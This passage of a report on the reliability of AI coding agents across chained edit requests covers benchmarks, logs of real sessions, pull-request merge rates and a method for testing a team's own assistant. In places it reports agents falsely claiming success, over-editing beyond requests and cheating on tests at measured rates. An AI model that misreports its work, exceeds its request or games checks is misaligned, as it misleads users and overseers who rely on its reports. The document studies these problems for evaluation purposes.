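| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No harness beat mini-swe-agent with any model. Seven of the 12 differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the other five are clear losses. These include all three for GLM-5.3-Flash, which broke working tests much more often in the richer harnesses. When a chain failed in both mini-swe-agent and another harness, the first failure came at the same request in 139 of 264 cases.

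In *ProductWebBench*, the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice between two strong models, and mini-swe-agent again came first. The two experiments suggest that a harness can easily make results worse, and that extra features don't necessarily improve them. Neither experiment tested a harness that reruns the tests for every earlier request after each change, which seems to be what is needed to address these failures.

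### Does the code itself decay?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) finds that code written by agents gets steadily worse as the agents extend it. This seems to contradict the result of the test of agents' own code.

Their benchmark, released in March 2026, has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. The agent starts with an empty folder and must extend its own program at every step, again with no memory of earlier conversations. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. The descriptions specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to work with it in later steps.

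None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the steps, or 28.1% when tests carried over from earlier steps are excluded. These scores are much lower than BOBA-Bench's, but the steps are much larger, and the hidden tests include edge cases that the agent has to work out for itself.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. They give each function $f$ a weight

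$$m(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function. It rises by one with every branch or loop. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose the script for the shop's page has one large function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, so it weighs $16 \times 10 = 160$. Four small functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so each weighs $4 \times 5 = 20$. The erosion is $160/(160+80) \approx 0.67$. If the assistant keeps adding discount rules to the large function, the erosion rises.

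Erosion increased during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 in eight steps, partly because it handled seven options with near-identical blocks of code. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. It rose over time in 53% of those projects.

Erosion grew about five times faster per benchmark step in the agents' code than it did per sampled change in the human projects. These rates are harder to compare than the levels of erosion, because a benchmark step adds a substantial feature, while a human change may fix a single line.

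The two benchmarks' results are compatible because they measure different things. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether an agent could complete the next request from its own working code, and it nearly always could. Orlanski and colleagues measured how the code looks, and an agent can manage a 240-line function that a human developer would hate to maintain. They did not test whether the same agent would have done better at a given step with cleaner code.

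Another difference is that BOBA-Bench's agents add to projects whose developers have already chosen a structure, while SlopCodeBench's agents choose the structure themselves. Poor early choices could matter more in SlopCodeBench, and BOBA-Bench's comparison would not show this effect.

A test of different prompts gives some evidence that decay isn't a major cause of failures. Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid a list of bad habits, such as needless checks and overcomplicated designs. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4's code became cleaner and passed slightly less often, and GPT-5.3-Codex's became cleaner with no change in its success rate. If messy code were a major cause, cleaner code should have raised success rates at least a little. The test isn't conclusive, because the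 instruction may have distracted the models from getting the program right, and the result could differ over a hundred steps.

The cleaner code also kept decaying in most cases, but from a better starting point. A team that plans to maintain the code by hand has reason to care about this decay even if its agent's success rate doesn't suffer. Another reason is cost, since the average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, though the programs had also grown.

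### Starting each request from correct code

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a series of requests with the same requests taken separately. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 26 tasks of five to 15 rounds each. The user sometimes corrects or reverses an earlier request. For example, the shop's owner might first ask for free delivery above $50 and later change the limit to $75. The agent keeps its conversation history from one round to the next.

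In the series, an agent continues only while its program passes every test that still applies. It has four attempts at the whole task and gets credit for a round if any attempt reaches and passes it. In the separate version, the agent gets one attempt at each round, starting from a correct solution to all the earlier rounds.

| Model | Rounds passed in series, best of four attempts | Rounds passed separately |
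|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9% | 59.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the 13 agents on separate rounds but third in the series. Averaged over all the agents, the pass rate in the series fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth. The separate rounds did not get harder in the same way, and their pass rates stayed between 52% and 57% from the third round to the eighth.

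A large part of the gap comes from how Shen and colleagues score the rounds, although they attribute much of it to the state of the agent's own project. As in Web-Bench, every round after the first failure counts as zero. An agent with a steady 77% chance of passing each round would get through all five only $0.77^5 \approx 27\%$ of the time, even if its earlier code did no harm. The fall over successive rounds is therefore mostly due to the compounding chance of failure. BOBA-Bench continues after a failure, so it better shows how a mistake affects later work.

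The causes of failure also differ. Missed requirements caused 87% to 90% of failures in EvoCode-Bench, for both strong and weak agents, whereas regressions were the most common cause in BOBA-Bench. EvoCode-Bench's persistent conversation may explain part of the difference, since an agent that remembers its earlier work is less likely to undo it by accident. Requests to change earlier work were also harder than additions. In early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the requests that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected it and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier request.

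Two other benchmarks, SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI, also carry an agent's earlier work forward. SWE-Milestone has agents build 98 successive milestones in seven projects, and Orlanski and colleagues report that its pass rates fall from 80% to 38%. They also point out that SWE-CI uses public projects that models may have seen in training. BOBA-Bench has the same weakness. Given the first part of a change from its projects, three of the Claude models reproduced the rest almost word for word 14% to 19% of the time, but they did not complete noticeably more chains in the projects they had memorised.

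### When smaller requests work better

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for everything at once is less reliable than asking in stages, even if every extra request is another chance to fail. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, published in October 2026, has 61 tasks in 34 existing projects. The projects span five programming languages and include command-line tools, web services and browser applications. Each task develops one feature over two to eight stages. In the drawing program Excalidraw, for instance, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, then asks for the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape.

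Twelve models tried every task in Claude Code, under three conditions. In the first, the agent received the full specification at the start. In the second, it received the requirements in stages. The third added reports of failures, with up to two chances to correct each stage. All three conditions ended with the same tests, which covered all the requirements and the project's original behaviour.

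| Model | Full specification | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

In FeatureLoop, all 12 models did better when given the work in stages than when given the full specification. This is compatible with reliability falling over a chain of requests, because FeatureLoop divides a fixed amount of work into smaller pieces, while in BOBA-Bench the amount of work grows with every request.

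Suppose the shop's owner wants three related features. An agent that gets them all in one message might succeed 40% of the time. If it gets them one at a time and has an 80% chance with each, the chance that everything works is 80% after the first request, 64% after the second and

$$0.8^3 \approx 51\%$$

after the third. Reliability falls with each request, yet the final result is still better than 40%. If the owner then keeps going and asks for a fourth and fifth feature, it drops to 33%.

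The staged version also helped the agents in ways other than making the steps smaller. Each request came in a new turn, which gave the agent another chance to look at the code. The benchmark left out any part of a request that already worked, so the agent could tell from a new message that something was still missing. The series were also short, averaging just over two follow-up requests, and the agent could remember the earlier conversation. FronTalk had longer series and mostly older models, and most of those models did better when they were given all the requests at once.

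FeatureLoop's agents also broke earlier work. In the runs with failure reports, 11.4% of the requirements that had worked failed a later check. That is about twice the rate in EvoWeb, though the two benchmarks recheck old features on different schedules. In the tasks that no model completed, 32.4% of the failures occurred because different parts of the program had inconsistent values for the same data, compared with 2.6% in tasks that some models solved. On the shop's page, for example, the basket might show a discounted price while the order form still uses the old one.

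Asking in steps is probably better for an owner who already knows what the page needs, at least for a handful of related features. The advantage shrinks if nobody checks the early steps, because later steps may build on a mistake.

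## What do records of real coding sessions show?

People who work with coding agents interrupt them or object to their work on about half of all turns, while agents in BOBA-Bench complete about 95% of single requests. These figures measure different things, because a hidden test checks what the code does, whereas a session record contains only what the user noticed and chose to say.

### How often users push back

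The figure comes from *SWE-chat*, which collects sessions from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs coding agents. Entire links each session to the resulting commit (the set of changes the developer saved to the project) and records which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in more than 700 public repositories.

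In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the total, users interrupted the agent on 4.5% of turns. On 45.7%, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. In one case the agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. The failure would have gone unnoticed if the user had not checked.

The pushback rate is an imperfect measure of how often the agent fails. A message like "actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked. The rate also misses faults that users don't notice. If an edit breaks the contact form and the shop's owner never tries it, the session contains no pushback about it. The labels themselves are also unreliable, because an AI model assigned them, and it agreed with people on whether a message was pushback in only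 79 of 100 examples.

An AI judge also rated how well each session met the user's requests. The average score was 73.2 out of 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. The average for all sessions is probably lower, because the collection leaves out sessions that the user abandoned without committing anything. If a fifth of all sessions were abandoned this way and scored zero, the average would be $0.8 \times 73.2 \approx 58.6$.

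Users pushed back 74% of the time on requests about the visible part of an application, one of the two highest rates among 20 topics. Agents may be worse at this work, but users may also push back more because they can judge a page by looking at it, which they can't do with a database query.

### How much of the agent's code survives

In a later release of *SWE-chat*, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit, and users deleted most of the rest. The first release, in April 2026, gave 44.3%, which other papers still quote. The number of repositories more than tripled between the releases and the mix of agents changed, so the rise doesn't show that agents improved by that much.

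How much of an agent's code survives is a poor measure of its correctness. More of the agent's code survived in sessions where it wrote nearly everything in the commit (65.0%) than in sessions where the user wrote part of it (55.9%). The users who left nearly everything to the agent may have received better code, or they may have checked less. Their commits introduced about four times as many potential security flaws per line as commits that people wrote themselves, according to an automatic scanner. Deleted code isn't necessarily wrong, since a developer may try an idea and drop it.

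Accepting a suggestion also doesn't mean a developer will keep it. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* tracked accepted code completions and found that developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. The completions came from models of 2024 and early 2025.

### What users complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. An AI model found and labelled 16,118 such episodes, and people confirmed 93% of a sample as genuine. More than a quarter of the sessions come from the first release of *SWE-chat*, so the two sources are not independent.

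The table gives the share of episodes with each problem. An episode can have more than one.

| Problem | Editor assistants | Command-line agents |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Wrote faulty code | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misreported its own work | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 11.5% | 7.8% |
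| Ran a malformed command | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Several of these problems also appear in the benchmarks. Misreported work corresponds to a silent miss, and over-editing appears both as broken instructions and as work beyond the request. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Agents also lost track of earlier decisions in 4.3% of episodes, for example by going back to a previous page style or deleting something the developer had asked them to keep.

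Problems tended to occur in consecutive sessions. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. BOBA-Bench found a similar pattern after silent misses. The field data can't show whether one problem causes the next, because some projects are harder than others and some developers may complain more.

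The number of episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of them, while violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share. This could mean that agents' coding ability is improving faster than their ability to follow rules and report honestly. The mix of tools and tasks also changed over this period, but the trends went in the same direction for editor assistants and command-line agents.

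Most episodes (90.5%) took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust but did not damage the project, partly because developers stepped in. The logs show how an episode ended only 9.3% of the time. In 3% of those cases, the agent corrected itself without a complaint from the developer.

None of these categories measures the regression rate, because a broken existing feature would usually fall under faulty code, along with new features that never worked. It would also be counted only if the developer noticed it and said so.

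### What users leave out of a request

In 44% of the episodes where the agent misunderstood the developer, the request was missing something important. One developer asked for pagination, expecting numbered pages, and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls.

In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) analysed the logs of Transform Code, a feature of Google's code editor that changes existing code on request. They found that repeated prompting can be a sign that a developer is struggling. They also read unsatisfactory requests and identified five kinds of information that developers often leave out. Their tool, AutoPrompter, infers the missing information from the surrounding code and adds it to the request, which improved the correctness of edits by 27% on their test set.

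The result suggests that some edits fail because the request leaves out information, and that the existing code often contains it. This fits EDIT-Bench, where the hard problems had much shorter instructions. But Google's developers are professionals who work on one company's code, and an owner who doesn't know how the page works may leave out different things.

The logs also show that an accepted edit may still need work. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* reports that the Google developers edited the code by hand after 62% of the edits they accepted, and prompted the tool again after 12%. Some of that editing was probably repair and some the next step in their work, but the percentages don't separate the two.

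### When the user changes the code too

In benchmarks, the agent usually works on the code alone, but in real sessions the user often works on it too. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes by the user in 59.0% of the sessions in the *SWE-chat* collection. That is nearly the same as the total from the collection's own count, in which people wrote all the committed code in 25.0% of sessions and part of it in another 33.9%. The 59.0% figure therefore doesn't show how often users edit code while the agent is working on it.

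Still, a new kind of failure can occur when a person and an assistant edit the same page. Suppose the shop's owner asks for the sort button and, while the assistant is working, changes some prices by hand from "20" to "from 20". If the assistant then overwrites the page with a copy it read earlier, the new prices are lost. If it keeps them but doesn't notice the change, its script may fail to read "from 20" as a number and sort the rows in the wrong order.

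Tan and colleagues tested how agents handle incorrect edits by a user. For each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 wrote a plausible change, averaging seven lines, that conflicts with the correct fix. When the agent opens the relevant code, the harness inserts the change, and a simulated user says the problem is solved and asks the agent to build on it. This happens up to three times, and the user becomes more insistent each time.

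The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 points on average across nine models. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

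MiniMax M2.7 scored slightly higher than Qwen 3.7 Max when the models worked alone, but almost eight points lower with the conflicting edits. A benchmark without a user can therefore miss a large difference between two models.

To see why runs failed, Tan and colleagues examined the 526 runs in which a model failed a task it had solved when working alone. In 63.3% of these, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The paper's introduction gives this as a share of "failed runs", but the figure excludes tasks that the models couldn't solve alone. In one run, GLM 5.1 had to make a Django operation save to the right database. It corrected the faulty line but kept the user's new check, which skipped every database except the default one.

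Claude Opus 4.8 seldom kept the conflicting code. In one run, however, it mistook the user's messages for an attempt to hijack it, ignored them, and wrote the correct fix by itself. It never removed the code that came with those messages, so the finished file contained three copies of the user's edit.

Edits that helped with the task changed the average success rate of seven models by only 0.1 points, so an interruption alone does little harm. The simulated user is wrong more often than real users are, and it never admits a mistake. Agents usually had to override it to succeed, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they protect a person's good work.

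We don't yet know how often assistants overwrite people's changes in daily use. The closest evidence is the earlier result from *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, where most of the frontier models' errors undid the developer's edit, but that study used only 15 artificial problems.

### Which changes projects accept

Many agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or turn down. *AIDev* (2026) describes a large collection of these requests from GitHub. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 requests from more popular repositories. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

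The rate depends heavily on which requests a study includes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) kept only closed requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, and 61.3% of those had been merged. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept closed requests on which someone other than the creator had commented, and Copilot's rate rose from 43.0% to 68.0%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate each agent's chance of a merge, and reversed the order of two others:

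| Agent | Full set of 33,596 | Other study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 73.5% (estimated) |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 84.3% (estimated) |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% (closed and discussed) |

Merge rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing an assistant. People also decide which tasks each agent gets, and an agent given mostly documentation will have a higher merge rate than one given difficult bugs.

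Comparisons with human contributors have similar problems. In five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Once a reviewer had approved a request, the rates were almost the same (95% and 96%). Among requests without an approval, maintainers merged 12% of agents' and 61% of people's. Many of the human contributors may have been trusted members of the project, which would explain part of the gap. Rejection also doesn't prove that the code was bad. Earlier studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that many rejected requests were duplicates or had no reviewer following up on them.

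### What a merge leaves unchecked

Some accepted changes don't do what they were meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* ran 30 merged performance fixes by agents and found that only 18 clearly improved performance. Nine had no significant effect or made the code slower. Of the 28 fixes whose tests the researchers could check, 17 came with tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests couldn't show that the fix worked.

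Weak tests are common in agents' pull requests. Banik (2026, *All Smoke, No Alarm*) classified 86,156 changes to test files and found that 80.2% had weak checks or no explicit checks. Such tests can still catch a crash, but they would not catch a bug that puts 100 before 20 when sorting prices from low to high.

Some faults are found only after the code is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of agents' merged requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's requests. The 4.5% is a minimum because it excludes faults that nobody found and fixed in that time. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code in 182 repositories and found that agents' code needed more corrective work than people's, but not more maintenance overall. Agents' code was a heavier maintenance burden in projects that merged more code without review.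 Neither result separates regressions from new features that were faulty from the start.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to review 296 patches by five models. The patches had all passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each one.

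Maintainers don't always agree, so they also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR used that figure as the standard. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. By that standard, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than they did under the benchmark's own grading.

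The maintainers' main reasons for rejection were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. The last two support the audits that found that benchmark tests check too little. Tests don't measure code quality, which is a matter of judgement. GPT-5, which over-edited heavily when repairing planted faults, did worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

The maintainers found few cases where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. They reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. OpenAI found far more overly strict tests in the same benchmark, but it had selected problems that its model kept failing, where such tests are most likely to appear.

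The gap is probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, as human contributors normally can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

### Who is missing from the records

Most of this evidence comes from developers who work in public, many of whom like AI tools enough to log their sessions. A comparison group of developers working without AI is also getting harder to find. In a separate experiment on productivity, METR (2026) found that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which made its estimate of the tools' benefit unreliable.

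None of these sources covers small web edits by people who don't program. The shop's owner doesn't have a reviewer or open pull requests, and may not make commits either if they copy code from a chat window. The front-end sessions in *SWE-chat* are the closest match, but their users run agents from a command line and publish the logs.

The owner's requests are simpler than most of the work in these records, so the assistant may well get a larger share of them right. But an owner who suspects a fault can only try the page, not read the changes or run the tests as a developer could.

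## How can a team measure the reliability of its own assistant?

Published scores come from tests on other people's code, often with an older model in a different harness. A team can learn more by trying its assistant on a few dozen of its own past requests, if it first checks that its tests are sound.

### Six recommendations for a test set

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur end their audit of CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench with six recommendations for people who build public benchmarks. Most of the recommendations also suit a private test set.

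| Recommendation | Can a small team meet it? |
|---|---|
| Cover programming languages in proportion to their use | Yes, by testing the languages it works in |
| Match the kinds of software that people really edit | Yes, by taking requests from its own work |
| Include documentation, testing and maintenance edits | Mostly, though a person may have to read the results |
| Test that existing behaviour survives, confirm that the tests fail before the edit and pass after it, and report how much of the changed code they run | Yes |
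| Use independent problems, confirm that each can be solved, and publish data on their quality | Partly |
| Include new kinds of software, such as programs that coordinate AI agents | Only if it builds them |

The fourth recommendation matters most for incremental modification tasks. It would be worth following even if people made all the edits, since Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite a 2011 study in which 14.8% to 24.4% of human bug fixes caused regressions. Free tools such as coverage.py for Python and Istanbul for JavaScript measure how much of the code the tests run.

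The fifth is difficult for a team with only one application. All its requests concern the same code, so a model that misreads one shared function may fail many of them. Spreading the requests over different pages helps a little. The team should also describe its result as reliability on this application only.

### Choosing requests and recording the page

The simplest fair sample is the team's most recent requests, taken in order. If people pick requests from memory, they will probably choose too many that went badly. Each request should keep its original wording, even if it is short or vague, because the assistant will receive requests like that in daily use. For each request, the team also needs a copy of the code from just before the change and a correct solution, which can be the change it finally accepted.

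For the shop's page, the request is "add a button that sorts the table by price", which doesn't specify whether the cheapest product comes first. The checks can accept both orders, or the team can add "cheapest first" to the request, which makes the test clearer but slightly easier. The checks below assume the team has added those words.

Before writing any checks, someone should use the page and record what works at each screen size, as in ProductWebBench. On the shop page, for example, typing "lamp" leaves only the lamps, clearing the box brings the other products back, and the form sends a message. At this stage, Wu and colleagues installed, built and used every candidate website, and dropped those they could not reproduce. If a page sometimes fails to load for reasons unrelated to the assistant's changes, those failures will be wrongly counted as the assistant's.

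### Five checks for the sort button

The test page needs a fixed list of products, in an order that makes mistakes visible. For example, it could list a floor lamp at $100, an oak chair at $45, a desk lamp at $20 and a pine desk at $250, in that order. A button that does nothing and a script that compares prices as text would both leave these products in the wrong order.

Each check starts by loading a fresh copy of the page:

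1. Click the sort button. The table shows the desk lamp, oak chair, floor lamp and pine desk, in that order.
2. Type "lamp" in the search box and click the sort button. The table shows only the desk lamp and the floor lamp, in that order.
3. Type "lamp", click the sort button and clear the search box. All four products are back, in any order.
4. Type "lamp" without sorting. The table shows only the two lamps.
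5. Fill in the contact form and press send. One message goes out with the text that was typed.

Check 1 tests the new feature, and checks 2 and 3 test it together with the search. Check 3 accepts any order because the request doesn't specify what should happen to rows that were hidden during the sort. Checks 4 and 5 are preservation tests.

More of EvoWeb's tests cover the new feature alone, but the shop's checks concentrate on the combination because sorting four rows is simple. In EvoWeb, Nukrai and colleagues also keep each test short and independent of how the agent writes the code, and they supply any starting data themselves so that a setup mistake can't look like a fault in the feature. Both rules apply to the shop's checks unchanged.

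In Playwright, a free tool that operates a browser from a script, check 2 looks like this:

```js
test("sorting respects the search box", async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto("http://localhost:8000/");
  await page.locator("#search").pressSequentially("lamp");
  await page.getByRole("button", { name: /sort|price/i }).click();
  await expect(page.locator("#products tbody tr:visible td:first-child"))
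    .toHaveText(["Desk lamp", "Floor lamp"]);
});
```

The script looks for any button with "sort" or "price" in its name, so it doesn't reject an edit over the exact wording of the label. It reads only the rows a customer can see. For check 5, the test should intercept the message so the shop doesn't receive one after every run.

### Testing the tests

The team should now run all five checks on the original page, a correct solution, and some plausible wrong solutions. The sorting script shown earlier as a search-and-replace block can serve as the correct solution. A developer can write each wrong solution in a few minutes.

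| Version of the page | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Correct solution | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Compares prices as text | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Redraws every product | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Deletes the hidden rows | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
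| Loses the form's script | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

If the correct solution fails a check, that check is too strict or the test set-up is broken. If a wrong solution passes all five, the team needs another check. Without check 3, for example, an edit that permanently deletes every hidden product would pass the other four.

The original page must fail at least one check, or the assistant could succeed by doing nothing. In the 234 tasks whose original site Wu and colleagues could run, no site passed all 19 checks before the edit, although the closest passed 17. These trials show only that the checks handle the solutions someone thought of, so it is still worth having a person read some of the assistant's real edits.

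### Comparing screenshots

The five checks would not detect an edit that moved the shop's logo or removed its address. Screenshot comparison can detect such changes without anyone having to predict them. A tool takes a picture of the page before the edit, as the approved baseline, and another afterwards. It compares the two pixel by pixel and highlights any differences. A person then decides whether the differences are intended. If all of them are, the new picture becomes the baseline.

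The method also finds problems other than style. *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 189 issues that developers had discussed after such comparisons. Most concerned layout, appearance or colour, but 18.5% had other origins, such as missing content or a component in the wrong state. In one project, an improvement to the basic layers of the interface made a panel disappear from a separate component, and few teams would have written a test for that panel.

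Pixel comparison is prone to false alarms because browsers can draw the edges of letters slightly differently from one run to the next, and adverts and dates change by themselves. *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, July 2026) measured how well different methods separate real changes from harmless ones. GPT-5.1 made one change to each of thousands of artificial web pages, and people checked the results. Real changes included a missing button or a new price, while harmless ones included tiny shifts in position and slight changes of colour.

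| Method | Harmless changes ignored | Real changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 0% | 100% |
| Pixel comparison with some tolerance | 6.7% | 97.9% |
| SEN, trained on these pages | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| RMNet, trained on these pages | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision, untrained | 21.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, untrained | 99.6% | 65.7% |

The score is 0% because each harmless example contains a deliberate small change, which an exact comparison is bound to report. Two pictures of an untouched page may well be identical, so the score doesn't mean that every comparison raises a false alarm. The more useful result is that allowing some tolerance barely helped and already made the comparison miss a few real changes.

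The trained models did much better, but they had learned from the same kinds of pages and changes they were tested on, so they may do worse on a real shop. The two general-purpose models are small and old, so newer ones may well be better. A team should be careful about ignoring everything that Zhang and colleagues call harmless. If the owner asked only for a sort button, a slight change in text colour elsewhere is a sign of over-editing.

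Better preparation can prevent many false alarms. In *RippleGUItester* (2026), a study of automatic interface testing, 39 false alarms came from the timing of screenshots, which captured a blinking text cursor or half-loaded content, and another 39 came from layouts that varied between identical runs. *XBIDetective* (2025), which compares pages in different browsers, raised false alarms when a cookie dialog appeared in only one of the two screenshots. It raised fewer false alarms when it compared two versions of the same browser.

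For the shop, the team should use the same browser, screen size and products for every screenshot, close any pop-ups, and wait until the page has finished loading. It should first take two screenshots of the unchanged page, because any difference between them is noise. It should also capture the table, the form and the header separately. Otherwise, a correct new button that pushes the table down will make everything below the button look changed.

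Screenshots can't replace the browser checks, since a dead contact form looks the same as a working one.

### Running the edits from clean copies

The team should start each single edit in a new conversation and a new folder with a fresh copy of the code, because files or notes from an earlier attempt could help or mislead the assistant. The copy should also leave out any project history from after the request, which may contain the accepted solution. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a test with information it was not meant to have.

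The hidden tests belong outside the folder, and the team should run them only after the assistant has finished. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, shows that the risk of cheating varies widely by model. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rates reached 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

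These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios and don't predict how often a model will cheat on a sort button. Instructions can matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. If the project already has tests, the assistant should still have access to them, as it would in daily use, but the team should check whether it changed them.

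Single edits don't show how well the assistant builds on its own work, so the team should also run a short chain. For the shop, the five requests might be:

1. Add the sort button.
2. Mark products that are sold out.
3. Add a filter for products under $50.
4. Add a print button.
5. Show prices in euros.

The last request could easily break the sort or the filter if either one reads prices from the text on the page.

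After each request, the team runs the checks for that request and all earlier ones, without showing the assistant the results. The team continues after a failure and saves every result, so that it can later tell regressions from features that never worked. It should also try each later request once from a correct version of the earlier work. If the euro request fails in the sequence but succeeds from correct code, the code left by the earlier requests is a likely cause, though a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

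Failures accumulate over a series of edits, as they did in BOBA-Bench. If each edit succeeds 90% of the time, ten independent edits all succeed only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time.

### What 50 results can tell you

Suppose the team tries 50 different requests once each, and 45 succeed. The measured rate is 90%, but another 50 requests of the same kind would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

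The textbook interval works badly for small samples with rates near 0% or 100%, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If all 50 requests had succeeded, it would run from 100% to 100%, as if no failure were possible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Wilson interval as a better choice for small evaluations. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

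$$\frac{2s + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4s(n-s)/n}}{2(n + z^2)}.$$

With $s = 45$ and $n = 50$, this gives

$$\frac{93.8 \pm 9.2}{107.7},$$

or about 79% to 96%. At the lower end the assistant fails one request in five, and at the upper end one in 25. For 50 successes out of 50, the interval runs from about 93% to 100%.

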